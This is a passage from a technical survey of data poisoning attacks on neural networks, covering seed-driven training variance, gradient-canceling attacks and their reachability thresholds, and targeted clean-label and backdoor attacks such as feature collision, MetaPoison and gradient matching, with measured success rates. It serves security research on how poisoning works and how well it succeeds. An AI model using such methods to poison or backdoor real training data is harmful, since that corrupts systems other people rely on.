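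They traced this to the instability of training. In one test they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the original and changed networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and by 10.42 points after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but over a hundred such runs the predictions differed as much as they did with entirely new initial weights. Any randomness that changes the weights at all therefore has at least this much effect.

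The table shows how often two runs gave different predictions in several of the experiments. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Network and dataset | Standard deviation of accuracy, all sources varied (points) | Predictions that differ, all sources varied | Predictions that differ, one weight changed minimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.046 | 0.56% | 0.30% |
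| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.10 | 20.7% | 20.6% |

Linear models, by contrast, made exactly the same predictions on every test image after the same minimal change to one weight. Adding just one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy from zero to 0.28 points. The three-layer perceptron that Suya and colleagues attacked is therefore one of the unstable models.

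On clean MNIST, however, runs differed on fewer than 1% of test digits, so ordinary instability alone cannot explain the large swings under label flipping. The poison must have amplified small differences between runs, as nearly balanced labels would.

Another way to compare runs is to check whether they end in the same basin. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights but with different data order and augmentation, then measured the error along the straight line between each pair's final weights. For most networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. For LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, it rose by less than a percentage point.

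The larger networks settled on one basin after a short period of shared training. This took 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Kwok and colleagues found that wide, shallow networks, large batches and a slow initial increase in step size all made training more stable. But combining a wide, shallow network with a slow increase in step size did not remove the barriers caused by changes to the initial weights.

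Two networks in the same basin can still make different predictions, so these results need not conflict with those of Suya and colleagues, whose small MNIST network gave varying results even from fixed initial weights. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing any randomness, and final accuracy varied nearly as much as when they introduced randomness at the start. Frankle and colleagues' measurements suggest that the basin is usually determined by then. So an attacker who knows which basin a run will end in may still not know whether the attack will succeed.

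### Accuracy is steadier than single predictions

How much the seed matters to an attacker depends on what the attacker wants to change. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But the best runs on one set of test images were hardly better on other images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half.

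Errors on different images were nearly independent from run to run. One image, for example, was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, both would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and they were in 21.83%. Thousands of such outcomes largely average out, so total accuracy barely changes between runs even though the prediction on either image is hard to foresee.

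Jordan used this to separate chance from real differences in quality. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, out of n test images. If all errors were independent, the variance of the test error between runs would be

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Any variance beyond this comes from errors that occur together, with some runs worse across many images. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From this small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

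An indiscriminate attack on such a network might therefore have a fairly predictable effect, even when an attack on one test image does not. Attacks on a whole class, like that of Suya and colleagues, fall in between. If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on n images could not exceed 50/√n percentage points. The MNIST 1–7 test set has about 1,100 images of the digit 1, so the limit for that class is about 1.5 points. Accuracy can vary much more than this only if errors on those images tend to occur together, so that some runs misclassify much of the class and others very little of it.

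Jordan found such shared errors in two situations. The first was fine-tuning BERT-large, a language model, where the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. The second was testing on images unlike the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 points on sketches, compared with 0.034 on similar photographs. A victim of poisoning also trains on one distribution and is tested on another, which may produce the same kind of variation, although Jordan did not study poisoned data.

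Properties other than accuracy can vary far more. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. For each of 100 test images, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change within a small limit would alter the prediction. At one limit, the program succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run when accuracy reached 99.4%.

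Some of the spread may come from the verifier, which had five minutes per image. But the spread was smaller at limits where the average network passed or failed on most images. Likewise, the seed may look more important at a poisoning ratio close to the tipping point than it is at other ratios.

Recent work on language models also shows that fixing the seed does not remove all variation. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve question answering, repeating a run with the same seed shifted the average score by 0.0010 because of rounding, random sampling and the way the work was spread over devices. Changing the seed that orders the training questions had a larger effect, with a standard deviation of 0.0054 over three runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers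 usually give. A single poisoned run and a single clean run could therefore differ by more than the usual error bar even if the poison had no effect.

### Minima that differ only in the order of neurons

One objection to all this is that many of a network's minima may be the same function written in different ways. Take a network with one hidden layer that computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden neurons. Then

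W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb₁),

because Pᵀ restores the original order. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) describes the same symmetry for networks with any number of layers. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so every minimum has an enormous number of copies that make identical predictions.

In the example with two minima, if the model's output depended on w² rather than w, the minima at −1 and +1 would give the same function, and an attacker would gain nothing by moving a training run from one to the other.

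There is some evidence that reordering neurons can remove the loss barrier between separately trained networks. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms for matching the neurons of two networks. After matching, the straight line between two large ResNets had no barrier. The method did not work well for thin networks, and the paper concludes that reordering is only part of the explanation. For networks without nonlinear functions whose weights meet a certain condition, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that paths of minimal loss connect all minima once reordering is allowed.

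The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that it mostly concerns pairs of networks, with a new reordering for each pair. For all the networks to share a single basin, each would need one reordering that works with all the others at once. Kwok and colleagues saw no drop in the barriers after reordering, but could not rule out that a better matching method would lower them.

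Reordering a network's neurons never changes its predictions, so it cannot explain why two runs gave different answers on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 images. It also cannot explain why the success of Suya and colleagues' attack varies, because the attack compares models by their losses, which are the same for every reordered copy.

The symmetry does affect attacks that aim for particular weights. When the victim's seed is unknown, its weights can end up far from the target parameters even if the attack succeeded, because training may have reached a reordered copy of the target. Because the gradient has the same symmetry as the loss, poison that makes the gradient zero at the target parameters also makes it zero at every reordered copy. Training that reaches any of these copies gives the attacker the intended model.

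## Gradient canceling and the amount of poison a chosen model requires

Without training a model, an attacker can check whether a poisoned dataset gives zero gradient at the target parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) bases both a theory and an attack on this check. The guarantees for linear classifiers assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which nobody can verify for a typical neural network. Lu and colleagues require only a zero gradient at the target, a condition that can also be applied to neural networks. From it they derive a poisoning ratio τ below which no poison can meet the condition.

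### An earlier attack that simulates the victim

The same three researchers had published an attack without target parameters in 2022, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). It treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the victim) gives the best response. At each step, the attacker changes the poison in the direction of the hypergradient:

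−(∂²f/∂D_p∂w) · (∂²f/∂w²)⁻¹ · (∂ℓ/∂w).

Here f is the victim's training loss and ℓ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. The first two factors, with the minus sign, are the derivative of the victim's minimum with respect to the poison. By default, the attack alternates one such step with 20 steps of ordinary training on the current poison.

As in the example with two minima, the hypergradient follows one minimum and cannot predict where training goes once that minimum disappears. With a network, the simulation also differs from the real victim's training. The simulated model starts from weights already trained on clean data and keeps adapting as the poison changes, while the real victim trains from scratch.

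With 3% poison, TGDA lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a three-layer network and 1.11 for a convolutional network (CNN), and accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points for ResNet-18. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.07 points. These attacks were not optimal even for logistic regression, the convex model, since poison that Lu and colleagues made for the CNN lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison made for logistic regression.

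### Bad models close to the clean one

To see how much room there was for a stronger attack, Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with GradPC, which overwrites a trained model's weights directly, without poison or retraining. GradPC looks for the most harmful change to the weights within a limit on the size of the change relative to the weights.

| Model (MNIST) | Change in weights under TGDA | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy lost with a 50% overwrite | Accuracy lost with a 100% overwrite |
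|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 245% | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 55% | 1.50 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| CNN | 74% | 1.11 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

Much worse models therefore exist at similar or smaller distances from the clean one. The comparison is rough for the two networks, because retraining alone can move the weights a long way. GradPC also doesn't always find the worst change. With a limit of 10%, random changes lowered the CNN's accuracy by 27.13 points, while GradPC lowered it by only 0.44.

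The low damage from TGDA has two possible explanations. Either the attack searches badly, or no poison can make training produce these bad models.

### When poison can cancel the clean gradient

Fix the target parameters w. Let g(μ) be the average gradient at w over the clean examples, and g(ν) the average over the poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues call w *poisoning reachable* at ratio ε if some permitted poison gives

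g(μ) + ε·g(ν) = 0.

They write this using the poison's share of the combined dataset, λ = ε/(1 + ε), which is equivalent. Increasing ε never makes a reachable target unreachable, because the attacker can use ordinary examples for the extra points.

In some models, such as least-squares regression, an attacker who can freely choose an example's features and value can give its gradient any direction and size. A single extreme example can then cancel any clean gradient, so every target is reachable at every ε above zero.

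Logistic regression is different. With labels y = ±1 and x̃ = yx, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−w·x̃)), and its gradient is −x̃/(1 + exp(w·x̃)). When we take the inner product of the reachability condition with w, each poisoned example contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = w·x̃ is positive if the target classifies the example correctly.

This contribution can be as large as the attacker likes, but there is a limit to how negative it can be. The derivative of t/(1 + eᵗ) is zero when

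(t − 1)eᵗ = 1, or equivalently (t − 1)eᵗ⁻¹ = 1/e.

The Lambert function W(z) is the number that satisfies W(z)·exp(W(z)) = z, so t = 1 + W(1/e), or about 1.278. At this point 1 + eᵗ equals t·eᵗ, so t/(1 + eᵗ) equals e⁻ᵗ, which is t − 1. The maximum is therefore W(1/e), about 0.278. Poison at ratio ε can cancel at most 0.278ε of a positive inner product ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, which gives the threshold

τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0).

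If the inner product is 0.05, for example, τ is about 18%. With less poison than this, no choice of examples gives a zero gradient at w.

A positive inner product means that scaling the target down slightly would lower the loss on the clean data. The target is too confident on those data, so the poison must offset this with examples whose loss would fall if the target were scaled up. An example has the strongest such effect when the target gives its label a probability of about 78%. Examples that the target already classifies correctly with near certainty have little effect, and misclassified examples have the opposite effect.

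For logistic regression, τ is also sufficient if the attacker can use any features. The attacker places every poisoned example on the line through the origin in the direction of g(μ), so that its gradient lies on the same line. At the right distance from the origin, the poisoned and clean gradients cancel exactly. Because the loss is convex, the target then minimises it. Lu and colleagues checked this on a toy dataset of 200 points with two features, using targets that misclassify every point. Their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to zero only when ε reached τ.

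Weights that predict the same labels can have different thresholds. In one of their examples, the clean data are two positive points at −1 and 1 and a negative point at 0. Training gives a slope of zero and an intercept of ln 2, so the model labels everything positive. Doubling the intercept changes none of the predicted labels, but an attacker needs about 66% poison to reach the doubled intercept and none to reach the original.

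### More classes and more layers

With c classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the threshold becomes

τ(c) = max(⟨W, G(μ)⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0).

In the numerator, W is the weight matrix and G(μ) is its average clean gradient, while the W in the denominator is still the Lambert function. The denominator is about 0.278 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200. It grows with the number of classes because one example can affect the scores of all the wrong classes at once. With ten classes, an inner product of 0.05 therefore gives a τ of only about 4.5%.

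This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Multiplying the full condition by the weights gives a c × c matrix of equations, and the formula uses only the sum of the diagonal. Poison can make that sum zero while individual entries are nonzero.

For a neural network, Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the last layer, which they treat as a linear classifier of the features from the earlier layers. For the whole network's gradient to be zero, the poison must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers, and there may be no image that produces the features required. The amount of poison must therefore be at least τ(c) for the gradient at the target to be zero, but even that amount may not make the target reachable.

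Computing τ requires no training, so researchers have also used it to estimate how hard it is to change the prediction on a single test example.

### The attack and its results

Gradient canceling looks for poison that meets the reachability condition as nearly as possible:

1. Choose target parameters w, usually with GradPC, and calculate g(μ) there.
2. Take a random sample of clean training images as the initial poison and keep their labels.
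3. Calculate the size of the combined gradient, ½‖g(μ) + ε·g(ν)‖².
4. Change the poisoned images slightly to reduce it, move them back into the permitted set if necessary, and repeat from step 3.

The attack refines the KKT attack on linear classifiers and extends it to other losses and models. The weights stay fixed, so the attacker never has to simulate training. The search would be convex if the attacker could spread the poison over all possible examples in any proportions. The algorithm instead moves a fixed number of images, which is generally not a convex problem, and the search may stop too early.

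After the attack, Lu and colleagues trained each victim model from scratch on the clean data and the poison. They used CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) for ResNet-34, and MNIST for the other models. The next table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient canceling, 3% | 10% | 100% | ε = τ(2) | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
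| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 20.03 |
| CNN | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 24.77 |

With 3% poison, gradient canceling did between 2.5 and 9 times as much damage as TGDA, an older attack. TGDA had therefore caused much less damage than was possible, and its results were a poor guide to how well networks resist poisoning.

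### A zero gradient may be a peak, or out of the way

The example with two minima shows that training may not end at a target even when that target is reachable. The poisoned gradient in this example is w³ − w + εu, so a target w is reachable when εu = w − w³. The target −1 is reachable without any poison, but half of the runs from random starting weights end at +1.

Suppose the attacker can also insert examples with u = −10, and chooses −0.5 as the target. With 3.75% of this poison, the gradient at −0.5 is zero, so the target counts as reachable. But −0.5 is now a local maximum, so training moves away from it on both sides. Runs that start above it end at about 1.15, and the others end at about −0.65. If the starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attack raises the share of runs that end at a positive weight from 50% to 69%, which makes the negative weight the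 attacker wanted less likely.

Lu and colleagues note that their definition could include further requirements, such as curvature or stability. A curvature requirement would exclude the peak at −0.5, because the matrix of second derivatives cannot have a negative eigenvalue at a minimum. It would not exclude −1, which is a minimum that half of the runs miss.

A zero gradient does not establish that a neural network is at a local minimum, but later work has sometimes overlooked this. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, use gradient canceling to test methods for removing the influence of training data. They write that a model with vanishing gradients "will thus correspond to a local minimizer" to which ordinary training can converge.

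The retraining results are indirect evidence that training can produce a model useful to the attacker. When ε equals τ(2), the drop in accuracy for each of the three convolutional networks is within two points of the target's. This does not prove that training reached the target, because many different models have the same accuracy. Training clearly missed the target in one test with logistic regression. Halving the target weights leaves the target's accuracy unchanged, but with 100% poison the retrained model lost 79.55 points, compared with the target's 70.87.

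All these victims started from the same random seed, which makes the comparison between attacks fairer but doesn't show how much the damage varies from run to run. Ordinary variation is too small to explain the difference between 13.73 and 5.54 points, since Summers and Dinneen found a standard deviation of 0.18 points for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10. Poisoned training may vary more, as it did when Suya and colleagues flipped labels on a small MNIST network.

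A shared seed could also favour the attack. GradPC starts from a trained clean model, and a victim with the same initial weights as that model might be more likely to end near the target than a victim with different initial weights.

The experiments in the appendices to the 2023 paper vary the scale and source of the target, the defence, and whether poison replaces clean examples or adds to them, but not the initial weights. The chapter on gradient canceling in Lu's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (2025), has the same set of experiments.

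### Damage far below the threshold

Lu and colleagues calculated the τ values they report for these targets with the two-class formula, which they found predicted the results better, even though the datasets have 10 or 200 classes. But the bound they proved for these datasets is τ(c), which is smaller than the two-class value by a factor of about 4 with 10 classes and 11 with 200.

| Model | Reported τ(2) | Proven minimum τ(c), approximately |
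|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 115% | 29% |
| Three-layer network | 248% | 63% |
| CNN | 98% | 25% |
| ResNet-18 | 129% | 33% |
| ResNet-34 | 108% | 10% |

One of their tests suggests that τ(2) is too high to be a true minimum. They took logistic regression weights that TGDA had produced with 100% poison and calculated a τ of 233% for them. If that training run had converged and the calculation used the two-class formula, 100% poison was enough to reach weights that supposedly required at least 233%. The ten-class formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with TGDA reaching them with 100%. Gradient canceling with 100% poison lowered this model's accuracy by only 5.53 percentage points, compared with 8.97 for TGDA, so it does not always find poison that exists.

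Even by the lower figures, 3% poison cannot produce a zero gradient at any of the five targets. The victims still lost between 6 and 23 points, so training must have ended at other weights that were also bad.

The one-weight convex model shows how an unreachable target can still give an attack a useful direction. An attacker who aims for w = −1 with u = 10 needs 20% poison. With 3%, the weight still moves from 1 to 0.7, which helps an attacker who only wants to raise the clean loss.

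Choosing an easier target can increase the damage further. Halving the target weights lowered the reported τ for logistic regression from 115% to 54%, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. For the CNN, the same damage rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points. Lu and colleagues recommend discarding targets whose τ exceeds the attacker's budget, but with a 3% budget this rule would have excluded every target in the table.

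The threshold therefore limits how closely an attacker can reproduce one model, but not how much damage the attacker can do. Bounding the damage would require finding the smallest τ over all sets of weights that are bad enough, which may not be computationally feasible, according to a footnote in the paper. For a neural network, even that minimum would apply only to training runs that end at a stationary point.

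### Weaker results when the poison must look like real data

The most damaging poison had no limit on its pixel values. When Lu and colleagues clipped the finished poison to the range of the clean data, the damage at 3% poison fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the CNN and roughly halved for logistic regression. Unclipped poison was also easier to filter. Sever, a defence that removes training examples with unusual gradients, reduced the damage to the CNN from 9.55 to 5.55 points for unclipped poison and from 5.87 to 4.36 points for clipped poison.

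A stricter limit had a much larger effect in a follow-up by the same group. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) froze the feature extractor and trained only a linear layer on top of it. With 3% poison and no restrictions, gradient canceling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points. When a penalty kept the poisoned images close to real ones, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points. On a dataset different from the one used to train the feature extractor, the drops were 39.35 and 4.40 points. Training a linear layer is a convex problem, so the difference cannot come from training having several possible outcomes. The penalty made the attacker's search harder, and it may also have ruled out the most harmful images.

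Gradient canceling did much less damage in an independent test on a full network than in the original paper. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a poisoning ratio of about 2.6%, and required the replacements to have valid pixel values. The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-9 by less than one point, compared with the 13.73 points that Lu and colleagues reported for ResNet-18.

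The paper attributes the discrepancy to the limit on pixel values. That is plausible, but clipping removed only about half of the damage on MNIST, so other differences between the experiments, such as the network, the training procedure or the choice of target, may have contributed. Replacing images instead of adding them is an unlikely cause, since it made the attack slightly stronger in the original experiments. Attacks restricted to valid pixel values can still do serious damage. The new paper's attack, which follows the gradient through the whole training run, lowered accuracy by about 14 points under the same limit.

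## Targeted attacks on image classifiers, measured over repeated retraining

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested gradient canceling on victims that all started from the same random seed. Researchers who study targeted attacks more often retrain from many seeds, because the prediction on a single image varies between runs much more than overall accuracy does. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The attacker makes small changes to some of these images without changing their labels. The papers report the amount of poison as a percentage of the whole training set, so 1% means 500 images.

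### Copying the target's features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, began with victims that train only the last layer, a linear classifier of the features f(x) from a frozen network. The attack, called feature collision, starts from an ordinary image b in the class that the attacker wants the target t to be mistaken for. It looks for the image x that minimises

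‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the target. The second keeps x looking like b, so a person would still give it b's label.

Shafahi and colleagues made a classifier of dog and fish photographs mislabel a chosen test image by including one poisoned image among its 1,801 training images. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, retraining the last layer from random weights each time, and it always succeeded.

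The last layer's training problem is convex, but it has many solutions because there are 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples. The seed can therefore affect which solution training reaches, though this hardly matters to the attacker. In a linear classifier with weights w, the scores of the poison p and the target t differ by w·(f(p) − f(t)), which is tiny if their features, f(p) and f(t), nearly coincide. Any solution that puts the poison clearly on its labelled side of the boundary then puts the target there too.

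Matching the poison's features to the target's no longer works when the victim trains every layer, because training then changes the features. On a small network for CIFAR-10, retraining moved the poison's features back among those of its own class and left the target's where they were. Shafahi and colleagues got around this with 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. About 60% of their attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. The victim networks still started from pretrained weights, so the attacker knew roughly where training would begin.

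The attack's success rate also depended on the choice of target, at 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network was least sure about and 53% for randomly chosen ones.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor. For when the attacker doesn't, it proposes the convex polytope attack, which crafts several poisoned images so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs.

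### Averaging over many networks

*MetaPoison* was the first attack of this kind to succeed against networks trained from random weights. It simulates a short part of the victim's training by taking two training steps from a partly trained network, on data that include the poison. It then measures the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target with the label the attacker wants, and differentiates this loss back through the two steps to find how to change the poisoned pixels.

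When the poison was made with a single network, it overfitted to that network's weights and had little effect on others. The attack therefore uses 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and averages their adversarial losses. After each change to the poison, every network trains for one more epoch. A network that reaches the last epoch starts again from new random weights.

The average over networks estimates the expected adversarial loss over random starting weights and batch orders, so the attacker's outer objective involves a distribution of final weights w\* rather than a single set. The success rate rose as more networks were used, levelling off at around 24. Restarting the networks from new weights raised it from 51% to 60%, but with about 100 victims this difference could be due to chance.

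In one experiment, researchers targeted a single bird and trained 72 networks from different seeds at each of three poison levels. They used a version of the adversarial loss that is negative when the attack succeeds and positive when it fails. Without poison, the loss ended at around 12 and every run classified the bird correctly. With 5% poison, it ended at around −6 and almost every attack succeeded. With 0.5%, the losses fell on both sides of zero. The poison shifted the whole distribution of losses, and the seed decided whether the attack succeeded only when that distribution included values on both sides of zero.

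### Matching the target's gradient

Simulating so many networks takes a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that *MetaPoison* uses as much as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Their own attack, gradient matching, needs one pretrained network and about one epoch's worth of further computation.

The idea comes from an attack that the rules forbid. If the attacker could add the target itself with the wrong label, ordinary training would lower the adversarial loss directly. Gradient matching imitates this with images that keep their correct labels. Write L_adv for the adversarial loss and g_p for the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images. The attack changes the pixels to minimise

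1 − ⟨∇L_adv, g_p⟩ / (‖∇L_adv‖ ‖g_p‖),

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. It calculates both at the weights of the pretrained network, which stay fixed.

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about gradient descent. Let L be the training loss on all the data, h the step size and γ the angle between ∇L_adv and ∇L. Suppose also that the gradients of L_adv at any two points differ by at most M times the distance between them. One training step then changes L_adv by at most

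−h‖∇L_adv‖ ‖∇L‖ cos γ + (M/2)h²‖∇L‖².

If the angle γ is below 90°, a small enough step lowers the adversarial loss. If cos γ also stays above a fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, then by the proposition the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero.

The attack does not ensure that this condition holds. As Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, it aligns the gradients at only one set of weights, while the victim model passes through many others during training. It also aligns only the poison's gradient, whereas γ depends on the gradient of all the training data.

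The loss with two minima from the first section shows why the second gap matters. The attacker wants w to be negative, so we can set L_adv = w. Its gradient is 1 and each poisoned example has a gradient of 10, so the two are perfectly aligned at every weight. But with 2% poison, a run that starts at 0.5 moves right and ends at 0.879, because the clean examples' combined gradient is larger and has the opposite sign. Even when the condition holds, a zero gradient does not guarantee that the target's label has changed.

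Measurements suggest that the condition roughly holds in practice. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data and compared the adversarial gradient with the gradient of each training batch. The average cosine similarity between the two stayed positive in every epoch. With clean data, it was positive at first and then turned negative.

The experiment covered ten random combinations of target and poison class, with eight victims trained from new random weights for each. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a limit of 16 (out of 255) on the change to any pixel value, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs on ResNet-18, *MetaPoison* in 42.5%, and feature collision in about 1%.

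Random flips and crops during the victim's training cut the success rate to 32.5% if the attacker ignored them. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poison. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, changing 0.05% of the images gave a success rate of 80%. Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim for each target on ImageNet, so this result doesn't measure how much the seed matters.

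### Aiming at the worst nearby network

An attacker who optimises the average result over several networks may still fail on some of them. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) optimise for the worst case instead. They consider every set of weights whose training loss on the poisoned data is below some limit, and look for the poison that works best against the weights least favourable to the attacker.

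This goal is probably impossible to achieve if taken literally. A large network can usually fit both the poisoned data and the correctly labelled target, so the set almost always contains a network on which the attack fails. Ordinary training may rarely produce that network, but the definition does not weight outcomes by their probability.

He and colleagues approximate the worst case by searching close to one trained network. From its weights w, they move a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest, to

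w + ρ∇L_adv / ‖∇L_adv‖,

and use the adversarial gradient at this new point in gradient matching. The result should be poison that still works if the victim's weights are slightly different. The method does not look for other basins. In the loss with two minima, the minima are almost 2 apart at 2% poison, and a search with ρ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, would never get from one to the other.

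The change nevertheless raised the success rate of gradient matching against victims trained from new random weights, in all twelve combinations of dataset, amount of poison and pixel limit. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the rate rose from 72.9% to 80.1% at a pixel limit of 16, and from 35.4% to 48.4% at a limit of 8. Each figure is an average of 50 repetitions. If each repetition was a single success or failure, the standard error for a rate near 75% would be about 6 points, twice what the paper reports. Some of the individual gains could then be due to chance, but chance could hardly explain gains in all twelve combinations.

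Gradient matching had a much lower success rate in tests by He and colleagues than the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had found. The later team attributes the difference to longer training, since its victim models trained for 160 epochs and the earlier ones for 40. The success rate therefore depends on the victim's training schedule as well as on the random seed.

### Success rates in a common benchmark

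In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues examined how much such details matter. They reproduced four attacks, two of them backdoors, in settings close to the original ones, then changed one feature at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, mostly over 100 trials.

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
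|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalised data with random flips and crops, standard optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

(The text of the paper gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope in the second row. Convex polytope already used a ResNet-18 in its original setting, and the clean-label backdoor already faced an unfamiliar architecture, so those two figures repeat the first row.)

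Much of the attacks' original success depended on conditions that favoured the attacker. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used victim models trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models trained with the more common stochastic gradient descent were harder to poison. But feature collision's success rate was even lower, at 42%, when they kept Adam, so the flips, crops and normalisation explain the drop for that attack. Three of the attacks had also been tested with overlapping data for pretraining and fine-tuning, so the victim's features fitted the fine-tuning data from the start. Feature collision had no firm limit on pixel changes, and some of its poisoned images, which were supposed to look natural, were unrecognisable.

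The final benchmark included a test in which networks were trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with 500 poisoned images whose pixel values could each be changed by at most 8. Averaged over three architectures, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials, and no other attack succeeded in more than 2.7%. When Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the benchmark, it succeeded on 45% of ResNet-18 victims but only 8% of VGG11 victims, because they had made the poison with a ResNet-18. Making the poison with an ensemble that included VGG11 networks raised the success rate on VGG11 victims to 35%.

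The poisoning ratio alone is a poor measure of the attacker's resources. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the ratio at 1% and varied the size of the training set. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% with 5 poisoned images out of 500 to 26% with 500 out of 50,000, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. A threshold ε found on one dataset may therefore not apply to a larger sample of the same kind of data.

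Each trial in the benchmark changed both the target and the random choices made in training the victim model, so a success rate of 26% could mean that the attack always works on 26% of targets, or that it works on each target in 26% of training runs. Telling these apart requires training several victim models on the same poisoned data.

### Nine hundred attacks, each repeated eight times

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the first 100 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes, using gradient matching with 1% poison. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight victim models from different initial weights and counted a success only if the victim predicted the chosen class.

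The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were near it. In 58.67% of attacks, all eight victim models gave the attacker's label. In 17.44%, at most three did.

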